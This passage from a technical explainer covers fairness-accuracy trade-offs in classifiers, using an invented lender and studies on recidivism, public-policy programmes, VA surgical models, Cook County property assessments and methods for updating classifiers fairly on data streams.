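The cost also rises faster than the reduction in the gap. With applicants as evenly distributed as in the main example, reducing the gap from 0.20 to g costs

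240 × (0.20 − g)²

correct decisions a month. Halving the gap therefore costs 2.4 decisions, a quarter of the price of closing it. The lender makes the cheapest changes first, and each further change involves someone whose case is clearer. An operator that tolerates a small gap can save most of the cost, and it pays nothing if its best classifier is already within the tolerance, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves.

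Closing a different gap can reduce accuracy by much less. With 420 loans, the lender can bring the equal-opportunity gap to 0 by moving only about 17 acceptances, which lowers accuracy by 0.12 percentage points.

The loss of accuracy also depends on group size. If group B made up 4% of applicants instead of 40%, moving about 8 acceptances would close a parity gap of 0.20. Overall accuracy would barely change, even though the effect on each member of group B would be the same.

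Menon and Williamson attribute the loss of accuracy to alignment, meaning how closely the features that predict the label also predict the group. In the extreme case, everyone in one group would repay a loan and nobody in the other would, so a perfect classifier would accept all of the first group and none of the second. If the groups are equally large, any rule that accepts both at the same rate would be right exactly half the time. When the features hardly predict the group, a fairness constraint has little effect on accuracy.

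Lowering a discrimination score can reduce accuracy even when the groups have equal base rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues construct two populations with the same average risk, one of which has more people at high risk. A single risk threshold then produces different detention and false-positive rates in the two populations. Equalizing either rate means giving up the single threshold, which is the best rule.

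They measured the cost with records of 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County. They trained their own model of violent reoffending, fixed the share of defendants detained at 30%, and compared the best rule under each constraint with a single threshold. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
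|---|---|---|
| Parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold, however, detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not reoffend, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. The estimates also use new arrests to measure new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, the study overstates the loss from imposing the constraints.

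### When the labels are wrong

Biased labels undermine the argument about smaller sets, because a lender that learns from them chooses its best rule by the wrong measure. The loan officers in the earlier example approved all 360 good applicants in group A but only 120 of the 160 in group B. A classifier that copies the officers has a parity gap of 0.30 and is 100% accurate against their approvals and 96% accurate against repayment. A classifier that accepts exactly the people who would repay has a gap of 0.20 and is 96% accurate against the approvals and 100% accurate against repayment. An analyst with only the approvals would conclude that reducing the gap had lowered accuracy by four points. Reducing the gap further, from 0.20 to 0, would lower accuracy by either measure.

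When the training data are biased, a fairness constraint can lead training to the right classifier. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies data in which some of group B's positive cases are missing or wrongly labelled negative. Suppose the best rule would accept 300 people from group B, of whom 200 would repay and 100 would not. If two-thirds of the repayers are missing, the data contain about 67 people who repaid and 100 who did not, so training without the constraint would refuse all 300.

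Now require equal opportunity on the same flawed data. A classifier that refuses everyone in group B must then refuse everyone in group A as well, which causes a great many errors on A's sound records. The best rule still satisfies the constraint, because the missing repayers are a random selection and the rule accepts the same share of those who remain. When positive cases are missing but none has the wrong label, the constrained classifier is the truly best one if

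(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate, and β is the share of group B's positive cases that remain in the data. With r = 0.4 and η = β = 1/3, the left side is about 0.16, so the method works. A similar pair of conditions applies when some labels are also wrong.

A parity constraint can exclude the best rule even if that rule makes no errors. For example, if the rule accepts half of each group but half of B's positive cases are missing from the data, it accepts only a third of B's remaining records and so violates parity. Equalized odds works when cases are missing but not when labels are wrong, because accepting a good applicant with a negative label counts as a false positive. Giving extra weight to group B's positive cases corrects either problem alone, but can fail when the two occur together.

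The theorem assumes that the best rule has the same acceptance rate and the same error rate in both groups, that its errors are random, and that there is unlimited data. These assumptions imply equal base rates, so the theorem doesn't cover the lender, whose base rates are 60% and 40%. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary distributions, but still requires the most accurate classifier of the chosen type to be robust and to be fair on the true data.

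Wick and colleagues simulated data in which the true labels were independent of the protected attribute, then corrupted some of the labels. In a simulation based on COMPAS, fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the true ones. One of their methods also used unlabelled cases, penalising the model for the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

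In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), fairness improves accuracy in a simulation where the truth is fair, which is hardly surprising. Wick and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the result does not follow automatically, because a random classifier is also fair. They accept that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy where groups really differ. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair and that all the experiments used synthetic data. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the execution.

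*How to be fair?* (2024) describes another limit. In experiments by Wick and colleagues, every fairness method except the one that used unlabelled data failed when the bias came from which cases entered the training set. Reweighting, in turn, corrected that kind of bias but not wrong labels. An operator therefore needs to know how its data became biased before choosing a remedy, and can rarely tell from the data alone.

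### Better information about one group

A constraint lowers accuracy more when the features for one group are poor. If the lender knows little about group B, it cannot tell which of the extra applicants will repay, so many of the extra loans go bad. Better information can both improve accuracy and narrow the parity gap. Suppose rent records showed the lender exactly which of the 48 borderline applicants in group B would repay. It could lend to those 22 or so and refuse the rest. Accuracy would rise from 81.6% to about 83.8%, and the parity gap would fall from 0.20 to about 0.145.

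This does not contradict the argument about smaller sets, which compares rules that use the same features. New features enlarge the set of possible rules. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, argues more broadly that trade-offs do not always arise in practice. It cites earlier work in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had. Better features for group B may still leave a gap, as they do for the lender, and closing the rest of it would again reduce accuracy.

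### Four programmes where the cost was negligible

The best-known evidence for a small cost comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
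- safety inspections of rental housing in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in the state of San Salvador, El Salvador
- help for 1,000 school fundraising projects on the website DonorsChoose

Accuracy here meant precision, the share of selected cases that needed help. Fairness meant equal opportunity, where a programme reaches the same share of each group's cases in need. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group on one period's data and tested the thresholds on a later period, as a working programme would have to.

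Without adjustment, the chosen models in Johnson County reached white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than black people in need. Adjustment made the two rates nearly equal. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

A more elaborate method, which picked the best model for each group separately, did no better overall. It did worse for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Johnson County data, probably because having so few cases made the chosen model's precision look higher than it was.

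Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that little accuracy was lost because each programme selected only its highest-scoring cases. People in need are common just above and just below such a high threshold, so small shifts in the threshold are enough to equalise the groups. The researchers expect larger losses where a programme selects more people or where the features predict much less well for one group.

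Part of the apparent conflict between these results and the 9% rise in violent crime estimated for Broward County comes from the units. When the invented lender moves to parity, its overall precision falls only from 90% to 88.9%, but the number of bad loans rises by 11%. The two studies also tested different constraints, and equal opportunity can reduce accuracy far less than parity does. The four programmes show that a large disparity can be removed with little loss of accuracy, but they provide little evidence about a lender that accepts 42% of its applicants and wants parity.

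### When one class is rare

Plain accuracy can make a useless classifier look excellent. Suppose a bank offers a special loan for which only 50 of 1,000 applicants qualify, 30 from group A and 20 from group B, and compare two models:

| | Useful model | Refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted, A and B | 24 and 14 | 0 and 0 |
| Unqualified people accepted, A and B | 30 and 15 | 0 and 0 |
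| Accuracy | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Parity gap | 0.0175 | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.10 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.6% | 50.0% |

The model that refuses everyone has the best accuracy and the best result on both discrimination scores. Only balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, shows the problem. A fairness method that reports a smaller gap at the same accuracy may therefore have done little more than reduce the number of acceptances. Reporting the acceptance rate beside the other figures would show whether this happened.

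Balanced accuracy makes its own assumption about how much each kind of error matters. Menon and Williamson's definitions imply that it is highest when the threshold equals the base rate. The bank in this example would then accept anyone with more than a 5% chance of qualifying, which few banks would want. Recall (the true-positive rate) has the opposite flaw to plain accuracy, because a model that accepts everyone has a recall of 100% and no gap between groups.

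### Reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots accuracy against a discrimination score, with one point for each version of a classifier. To draw one, the lender does not have to retrain anything. It can estimate each applicant's chance of repaying once and then vary the two thresholds. For the main example, with 420 loans throughout, the curve runs through the points in the middle column:

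| Parity gap | Accuracy with the best thresholds | Accuracy with random refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 81.60% | 81.60% |
| 0.15 | 81.54% | 73.20% |
| 0.10 | 81.36% | 64.80% |
| 0.05 | 81.06% | 56.40% |
| 0 | 80.64% | 48.00% |

The last column describes a crude alternative in which the lender replaces a random share of its decisions with refusals. If a method's point lies below the best curve, different thresholds would give the same gap with fewer mistakes. The curve's slope shows how much accuracy the lender loses by reducing the gap further. Reducing it from 0.20 to 0.15 lowers accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, while reducing it from 0.05 to 0 lowers accuracy by 0.42.

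Menon and Williamson prove that the best possible curve for the parity gap always bends this way if performance is a weighted count of errors. Their proof does not cover the selection ratio. On German credit data, they compared the threshold method with an earlier one that builds the constraint into training. The threshold method was generally competitive and made fewer errors at the fairest settings.

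Curves from real data are noisier. Parity reduces the lender's correct decisions by 9.6 a month, but chance can move the difference between the two rules by up to about 19 decisions either way, even when both rules judge the same applicants. The lender would need about four months of complete labels to distinguish the loss from zero. Small dips and bumps in a published curve may therefore be noise, and a study that finds no significant loss of accuracy may have had too few cases to detect one.

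### What a single number hides

Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, propose a measure called Fairness Bonded Utility for comparing fairness methods without reading curves by eye. It starts from the original classifier and replaces 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its predictions with one fixed label. Joining these points gives a baseline, like the column of random refusals in the table. Each fairness method then falls into one of five regions:

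- win-win: performance and fairness both improve
- good: the method gives up some of one for the other, but stays above the baseline
- inverted: performance improves and fairness declines
- poor: the method falls below the baseline
- lose-lose: performance and fairness both decline

Methods in the "good" region are also measured by the area between their point and the baseline. The final output is the percentage of test cases in each region.

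For the invented lender, the baseline is very easy to beat. A method that cut the gap to 0.10 and lowered accuracy to 70% would count as good, although better thresholds would give 81.4%. In the special loan example, the baseline is too hard to beat if performance means plain accuracy, because replacing predictions with refusals raises accuracy from 94.3% to 95%. A method that removed the gap and kept accuracy at 94% would count as poor, even if it accepted most of the qualified people.

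Two methods with very different outcomes can also have the same area. Suppose the area is that of the triangle formed by the baseline and the horizontal and vertical lines from a method's point. For the lender, a method with a gap of 0.10 and 81.36% accuracy has the same area as one with a gap of 0.05 and 72.96% accuracy, though the second makes 84 more mistakes a month. Some operators might accept that exchange, but they can't make that choice themselves if they see only the area.

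The percentages pool several runs, performance measures and discrimination scores, so a method that always does well on parity and always badly on equal opportunity could come out as half good and half poor. Fairness Bonded Utility is useful for screening out methods that do no better than overwriting decisions at random, but an operator needs the separate figures to choose among the rest.

### Combining fair predictors online

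Updating creates a further difficulty, which can arise even if every available predictor is fair. In the theory of online learning, a learner has a fixed set of predictors, called experts. For each new case it decides how much probability to give each expert, then sees how every expert would have done. Its regret after T cases is

total loss of the learner − total loss of the best single expert

where a loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows in advance which expert will prove best, so a learner counts as successful if its regret per case shrinks towards 0.

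The standard method, multiplicative weights, starts every expert with a weight of 1 and reduces an expert's weight after each mistake. If each mistake multiplies the weight by 0.9, an expert with ten more mistakes than another has about 35% of the other's weight. With d experts, regret grows at most in proportion to √(T log d). For two experts and the lender's 12,000 applications a year, this bound averages roughly one extra mistake per hundred decisions, and the average halves when T quadruples.

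Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, asked whether such a learner stays fair if each expert is fair by itself. It does if cases are random draws from an unchanging population, because the learner soon finds the best expert and follows it. If the population changes, whether the learner stays fair depends on the fairness criterion.

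Their counterexample for equal opportunity needs only two experts. One refuses everybody, and the other is wrong in slightly more than a quarter of cases, whatever the group or label. Each treats the two groups alike. The groups are equally large, and half of each group would repay, but the order differs:

| | First half of the cases | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants who would repay | None | All |
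| Group B applicants who would repay | Half | Half |
| Expert that a low-regret learner follows | Refuses everybody | Wrong about a quarter of the time |
| Good applicants refused in group A | None to refuse | About 25% |
| Good applicants refused in group B | Nearly 100% | About 25% |

In the first half, refusing everybody is wrong in exactly a quarter of cases, so it is the slightly better choice. In the second half, it is wrong in three quarters of cases, so the learner has to switch. All of group A's good applicants arrive in the second half, but half of group B's arrive in the first. Overall, the learner refuses about 25% of good applicants in group A and 62.5% in group B, an equal-opportunity gap of about 0.375. The learner also violates equalized odds, which includes equal opportunity.

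This learner ignores group membership, but using group membership does not solve the problem in general. Blum and colleagues prove that when one group is smaller, an adversary that chooses labels in response to the learner can still force a gap. The gap can be nearly 0.16 if the smaller group makes up 40% of cases, and about 0.43 if it makes up 10%.

The learner can preserve equal error rates, meaning that the share of wrong decisions is the same in each group, counting false acceptances and false refusals together. To do this, it has to run a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group. Each copy does about as well as the best expert for its group, but no better. Since every expert has the same error rate in both groups, the two copies end up with nearly the same error rate.

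Error rates can differ between groups when the groups share a single copy of an algorithm, and also when each group has its own copy of a more capable algorithm that tracks changes in which expert is best. The more capable algorithm may make almost no errors in a group whose best expert changes once, but get half the cases wrong in a group whose labels are harder to predict. This is a problem for classifiers that must cope with concept drift, because they need to track such changes.

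Equal error rates are also a weak form of fairness. Blum and colleagues give the example of a college that admits every applicant from one group and none from another. If half the applicants in each group are qualified, the error rate is 50% for both groups.

The impossibility results rule out a general guarantee, but they describe the worst order in which cases could arrive, so they do not show how often real streams cause such gaps. A lender that checks each candidate model for equal opportunity, and then lets an algorithm switch between them based on recent accuracy, still has to measure the combination's decisions.

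## What ordinary model updates do to gaps between groups

Operators mostly update a classifier to keep it accurate for the population as a whole, and these updates can widen or narrow the gap between groups. The gap can also change without an update. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, used the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes differently in different groups over time. The term now also includes changes that updates cause.

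A performance figure can change greatly even when the model stays the same. At one hospital, staff using a model that predicts suicidal behaviour had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the same model to a much broader range of patients, and the median jumped to 136. Among the kinds of patient it had covered before, the median was 22. An operator that had updated its model that month could easily have blamed the update for the jump.

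### A moving score and a fixed model

Suppose the invented lender leaves its model and threshold alone for a year, and the base rate in group B rises from 40% to 50%. If it still accepts 67.5% of the people in group B who would repay and 5% of those who would not, its acceptance rate for the group becomes

0.50 × 0.675 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.3625

Nothing changes in group A, so the scores move as follows:

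| | Base rate of 40% in group B | Base rate of 50% in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, group B | 30% | 36.25% |
| Parity gap | 0.20 | 0.1375 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| False-positive gap | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Precision gap | 0 | −0.031 |
| Accuracy, group B | 84% | 81.25% |

An operator tracking the parity gap would see it shrink by almost a third, while one tracking the precision gap would see a new disparity and one tracking the equal-opportunity gap would see no change.

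Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result, assuming that each group's base rate can change but the distribution of features among people with the same label in the same group does not. A fixed classifier then keeps its true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) in every group, so the equal-opportunity gap does not change. The acceptance rate, which is base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR, changes linearly with the base rate, with slope TPR − FPR. Precision also changes with the base rate, but nonlinearly.

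For the lender, TPR − FPR happens to be 0.625 in both groups, so its parity gap stays at 0.20 if both base rates rise or fall by the same number of percentage points, as they might in a recession. A remark by Asiaee and Aryan suggests that the gap also stays the same when both base rates change by the same proportion, but this does not follow from their formula. If both of the lender's base rates fell by a sixth, its parity gap would shrink to 0.18.

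A lender that has achieved parity will usually lose it when base rates change. The version of the lender that accepts 42% of each group has a true-positive rate of 81% and a false-positive rate of 16% in group B. After the same rise in the base rate, it would accept 48.5% of group B, and its parity gap would change from 0 to −0.065. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that is better than random in both groups can't satisfy parity under both the old and new base rates unless the changes in the two groups cancel out.

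In their experiments on artificial data, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 while the parity gap ranged from almost 0 to more than 0.2. The researchers built the data to meet their assumption, so the experiments confirm the algebra but provide little evidence of how often real populations change in this way.

### The same rise with the opposite effect

The assumption is strong. For the lender, it means that next year's good applicants from group B look the same on paper as last year's, but there are more of them. An advertisement that attracts reliable borrowers might have that effect.

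Suppose instead that the same 400 people apply with the same records, but 40 who would have defaulted will now repay because their heating bills are lower. The base rate is again 50%. The model receives the same features, so it accepts the same 120 people, and the parity gap stays at 0.20. If the lender had refused all 40, it now accepts 108 of the 200 people in group B who would repay, or 54%, and the equal-opportunity gap rises from 0.075 to 0.21.

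So which score moves depends on whether the base rate rose because the applicants changed or because the same applicants became more likely to repay. The second case is concept drift in the narrow sense used earlier.

The lender can detect the first kind of change before any new labels arrive. Asiaee and Aryan estimate new base rates from unlabelled cases, and one of their methods amounts to solving the formula above for the base rate. An acceptance rate of 36.25% would give a base rate of (0.3625 − 0.05)/0.625 = 0.50. In the heating-bill case the acceptance rate is still 30%, so the same calculation would give the old base rate of 40%. The lender would not discover the change until the borrowers repaid, and even then it would learn nothing about the 40 people it refused.

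### What a correction does to the scores

If more reliable borrowers have joined group B, the lender's old scores are too low for that group. Asiaee and Aryan give the exact correction. The group's overall odds of repayment have risen from 40:60 to 50:50, a factor of 1.5, and each applicant's odds rise by the same factor. If the old scores were calibrated, someone with a score of 0.70 now has a 78% chance of repaying. With the threshold still at 0.7, the corrected model would accept anyone in group B whose old score was at least 0.61.

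This correction raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate in group B. The equal-opportunity gap therefore changes when the lender updates its model, even though the change in the population had not affected it.

However, ordinary updates don't correct each group separately. The odds should be multiplied by 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B, but a single correction fitted to all applicants would multiply everyone's odds by a number in between. Group B's scores would still be too low, and group A's would now be too high. The larger group A is relative to group B, the closer that number would be to 1.

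### Ten years of surgery at veterans' hospitals

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested updates of this kind on 1,739,666 surgical cases at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three random forests on cases from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, be readmitted unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. About 1% of operations were followed by death, 8.6% by readmission and about 2% by pneumonia. The models did not use race or ethnicity. The researchers scored each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

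Clinical papers such as this one use "discrimination" to mean a model's ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who don't, so high discrimination is good. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, which in 2013 was 0.851 for the pneumonia model and 0.760 for the readmission model.

Each model ran in two versions. One stayed as it was in 2013. The other had a drift detector that triggered an update when calibration worsened in the whole population. A statistical test, weighted toward small changes, then determined whether to keep the model as it was or apply one of three corrections to its predicted risks. The researchers never retrained the forests. Over the ten years the process corrected the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

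If such a correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, it has the same effect on yes-or-no predictions as moving the threshold for everyone. It can't improve the ranking within either group, and any effect on the gap depends on how many patients in each group were close to the threshold.

The main results differ by outcome, group and measure:

| Outcome and groups | Measure | Without updates | With updates |
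|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, Black and White | Accuracy | Fell in both groups, with a stable gap | Recovered in both groups, with a stable gap |
| Pneumonia, Black and White | Accuracy | Gap widened | Both groups improved, but the wider gap persisted |
| Readmission, women and men | Accuracy | Gap widened | Gap returned to near its initial size |
| Mortality, women and men | Accuracy | Gap widened | Gap widened less |
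| Pneumonia, women and men | Accuracy | Gap widened | No detectable difference |
| Pneumonia, women and men | Calibration | Gap narrowed | Gap stayed near its initial size |

In the last row, the model's calibration was stable for women but got worse for men, which narrowed the gap between them. The updates then improved calibration more for men than for women, so the gap widened again. Judged by the gap alone, the model without updates was fairer, but only because its calibration for men had worsened.

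Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating reduced some of the widening in the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men. Their own test showed no sign of this, with p-values of 0.73 to 0.75, so the table uses the test result.

The accuracy rows also need careful interpretation because the outcomes are rare. About 98% of patients did not develop pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how often the model raised false alarms. In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of pneumonia cases it caught was 18 points lower for women.

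Updates to the readmission model had a similar effect over time. They brought accuracy back to its initial level or better, but the share of readmissions the model caught fell below where it had started. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the updates presumably lowered most patients' predicted risk and left fewer above the threshold.

### Why the size of the group matters

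Men accounted for 1,580,989 cases and women for 158,677, about ten to one. Davis and colleagues think this is probably why updating the pneumonia model helped men more. To see how this can happen, suppose a model overestimates men's risk by 2 percentage points and is right on average for women. A correction fitted to everyone together subtracts about 1.8 points from every patient's risk. This nearly eliminates the error for men but makes the model underestimate women's risk by about 1.8 points. With equal numbers of men and women, the correction would be 1 point, leaving men's risk overestimated by 1 point and women's underestimated by the same amount.

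The study's findings were less stark, since updating also improved the readmission model's calibration for women. But the trigger has the same weakness as the correction, because a drift detector that monitors the whole population will respond slowly, or not at all, to a problem that affects only 9% of it.

Small numbers also make gaps for women harder to measure. The 2013 test data contained about 2,600 women, and fewer than 60 of them could have had pneumonia. The 95% interval for the 18-point difference between women and men runs from 1 to 34 points. For the same reason, the researchers limited racial comparisons to Black and White patients.

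They call the work exploratory. They tested for trends in many combinations of outcome, group and measure, using a stricter significance level of 0.01 but not correcting for the number of tests. The results show that the same updating procedure can have quite different effects on different gaps, but they are weaker evidence of which effect another hospital should expect, particularly if it retrains its models instead of correcting their output.

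### One valuation system in three housing markets

The veterans' study could not separate the effect of an update from the state of the population when the update was made. Liu (2026) had a better chance to do so in *Fairness Drift*, because Cook County, Illinois, introduced one new system in three places at different times.

The county assessor estimates what each home is worth, and the owner's property tax depends on the estimate. Liu divides each home's assessed value by its sale price, because valuations aren't yes-or-no decisions and so have no acceptance rates to compare. If cheap homes have higher ratios than expensive ones, their owners pay a higher effective tax rate, and the system is called regressive.

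The old system fitted a linear regression to each township, and staff then adjusted values by hand without documenting the changes. The new one uses much more detailed location data and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The county reassesses one region a year and keeps each region's values in force for three years. The new system therefore reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

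Liu measures regressivity as the slope of the logarithm of the ratio against the logarithm of the sale price. A slope of 0 means no relationship. In Chicago the slope was −0.43 in 2020, so a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 26% lower. To estimate the new system's effect, Liu compares the change in this slope with the change over the same period in other regions, which in Chicago's case had not yet received the system.

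| | Chicago, 2021 | Northern suburbs, 2022 | Southern suburbs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error before | 40.0% | 17.1% | 26.7% |
| Average error after | 28.0% | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| Effect on the slope | +0.216 | +0.042 | +0.007 |
| Standard error | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.033 |

The reform removed about half of the regressivity in Chicago. In Liu's illustration, the owner of a $200,000 home there would owe about $660 less a year if the whole relative change went to the cheaper home. The effects in the suburbs are indistinguishable from zero.

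In the north there was little to correct, since assessments were already fairly accurate. The south is more puzzling, because in 2017 it had been as regressive as Chicago. Liu's explanation is that changes in house prices had already removed part of the disparity. For example, a home worth $100,000 and assessed at $120,000 has an assessment-to-value ratio of 1.2, while a home worth $400,000 and assessed at $400,000 has a ratio of 1. If the cheaper home gains 50% in price and the more expensive one gains 25% while the assessments stay frozen, both ratios fall to 0.8, and the disparity disappears without any action by the assessor.

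In the southern suburbs, prices nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022 in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. By the time the new system arrived, the part of the regressivity that came from differences between neighbourhoods had disappeared.

The trend stopped in 2023, when prices rose by 4% in the cheapest neighbourhoods and 6% in the most expensive. The new system had been trained on sales from the boom, and its values were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, prices in fast-rising neighbourhoods kept rising after the 2021 reassessment, so the same system set values there too low. Many of these neighbourhoods were cheap, so that error made Chicago's assessments less regressive. Part of the apparent success in Chicago therefore came from price rises after the reassessment.

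The evidence on race is less clear. Before the reform, Chicago neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had higher ratios overall, but lower ratios than other neighbourhoods when Liu compared homes of the same price. The reform narrowed the gap between same-price homes, but the change was not statistically significant in Liu's preferred test.

The evidence from Chicago is also limited. Only three regions took part, so Liu uses a test designed for small numbers of regions. It gives a p-value of 0.03 or 0.08 for the effect on the price slope, depending on whether the analysis also allows for race. The county changed its model, data and procedures together, so the effect can't be attributed to the model alone. In 2021 it also applied an extra adjustment intended to prevent regressivity, though Chicago's 2024 reassessment achieved about seven tenths of the flattening without it.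 In the northern suburbs, the slope was unchanged at first but rose by 0.105 in 2025, at their second reassessment under the new system.

A lender that sets credit limits once a year faces the same timing problem, although replacing a whole valuation system is a bigger step than a monthly update. Audits just before and just after the yearly review can differ because of the review, what happened to borrowers in the meantime, or both. Liu suggests letting market movements trigger audits, but has not tested whether this would work better than a fixed schedule.

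### What an accuracy check guarantees

A common rule is to adopt an update if it is at least as accurate as the old model on recent cases. Overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their size, so the rule allows losses in some groups if gains in others make up for them. If an update raised the lender's accuracy from 80% to 84% in group A and lowered it from 84% to 80% in group B, overall accuracy would rise from 81.6% to 82.4%, and the update would pass.

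The protection is weakest for small groups. A gain of one percentage point in group A can hide a loss of 1.5 points in group B. In the veterans' data, a gain of one point for men could hide a loss of almost ten points for women.

Checking accuracy separately in each group would rule out such losses, but the gap in who gets loans could still widen. Suppose an update did not change decisions for group A but made the lender refuse 20 more people in group B: the 12 borrowers who default and 8 who would have repaid. Accuracy in group B would rise from 84% to 85%, while its true-positive rate would fall from 67.5% to 62.5%. The equal-opportunity gap would grow from 0.075 to 0.125, and the parity gap from 0.20 to 0.25.

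Running the old and new models on the same cases also separates the effect of an update from a change in the population. Ceross and Zhu did this with US census records from 29 states. They trained a model on data from 2013 to predict whether people were employed, then compared a version updated at fixed intervals with the frozen original over ten later years of data. Updating narrowed the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 percentage points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record counted for the number of people it represented.

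The false-positive rate for Black people was higher with updating under both weightings, by 0.56 and 1.06 points, so the narrower gap under the first weighting did not mean fewer false positives for them. Whether the extra false positives would hurt anyone depends on how the prediction is used, but measuring only the gap would have missed them.

Even this comparison can understate how much an update widens a gap. Auditors often compare only the sizes of the gaps, ignoring which group has the higher rate. Chance differences in either direction then count as positive gaps and never cancel out. Ceross and Zhu work through a case with 500 relevant people in one group and 2,000 in the other, where the old model has no true gap and the new one has a gap of 5 points. Chance makes the old model's gap look like 2 points on average, so the update seems to have added only about 3. Averaging over more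 periods doesn't help, because each period contains the same bias. Keeping the sign of each gap removes this bias, although gaps in opposite directions can then cancel each other over time. An operator can avoid both problems by reporting each group's rates under the old and the new model.

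## Updating rules that limit discrimination

Since 2019, researchers have designed updates that directly limit the gap between groups. An operator can alter the cases before the model learns from them, change how the model learns, or adjust the model's decisions without changing the model. The designs from 2019 to 2021 are simple enough to work through by hand, and later methods build on them or compete with them.

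### Correcting each chunk before training

In 2019, Iosifidis and colleagues took two techniques from work on fixed data sets and applied them to a stream, one chunk at a time:

1. The current model predicts every case in the new chunk.
2. The operator computes the parity gap in those predictions.
3. If the gap exceeds a tolerance, the operator corrects the chunk.
4. The model trains on the corrected chunk, or on the original one if the gap was small enough.

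The first kind of correction is label swapping, which researchers also call massaging. With n_A and n_B applicants and a_A and a_B acceptances, the number of labels to swap in each group is

(a_A × n_B − a_B × n_A) / (n_A + n_B)

For the invented lender, this is (300 × 400 − 120 × 600)/1,000 = 48. We assume for now that the lender knows whether each applicant would have repaid. It changes the labels of 48 applicants in group A from repayer to defaulter, and of 48 in group B from defaulter to repayer. The training data then label 312 of the 600 applicants in group A and 208 of the 400 in group B as repayers, which is 52% of each group.

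To choose the 48, the operator trains a second model on the chunk and ranks the cases by their estimated chance of repaying. It then switches the labels of the lowest-ranked good borrowers in group A and the highest-ranked bad borrowers in group B. These cases lie closest to the decision boundary, where changing a label should affect the model least.

The formula uses the gap in the model's predictions, although the swaps change the labels. It is equivalent to gap × n_A × n_B/(n_A + n_B), which for the lender is 0.20 × 240 = 48. The lender's labels happen to have the same gap as its decisions, 0.20, so 48 swaps close the gap in the labels. If the decisions had a gap of only 0.10, the formula would give 24 swaps, which would leave a gap of 0.10 in the training labels.

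Reweighting, the other correction, keeps every label and changes how much each case counts. The weight for a combination of group and label is the number of cases there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. For good borrowers in group A, the first number is 600 × 0.52 = 312 and the actual number is 360, so the weight is 312 / 360, or about 0.87.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
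|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |
| Group A, would not repay | 240 | 1.20 | 288 |
| Group B, would repay | 160 | 1.30 | 208 |
| Group B, would not repay | 240 | 0.80 | 192 |

The weighted totals match those after 48 swaps. Reweighting spreads the change over all 1,000 cases, while swapping concentrates it on 96 of them.

Label swapping cut the parity gap on US census records from 19% to 4% when the learner was nearest neighbours, and accuracy fell by almost 1%. Swapping generally did better than reweighting. Nearest neighbours responded best to swapping, but reweighting could not help it because it ignores weights. Online naive Bayes, which adds each case to its running counts, still discriminated on the artificial stream after correction. Equalising labels across groups leaves proxies for group membership in the features, and naive Bayes can count several related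 proxies separately.

Iosifidis and colleagues also compared letting the old model keep learning from chunk to chunk with discarding it whenever a gap appeared and starting again from the corrected chunk. Models that kept learning usually did better, probably because a new one had seen only 1,000 cases. Two more variants trained only on corrected chunks. With a tolerance of 0, however, nearly every chunk needed correction, so these variants skipped very few.

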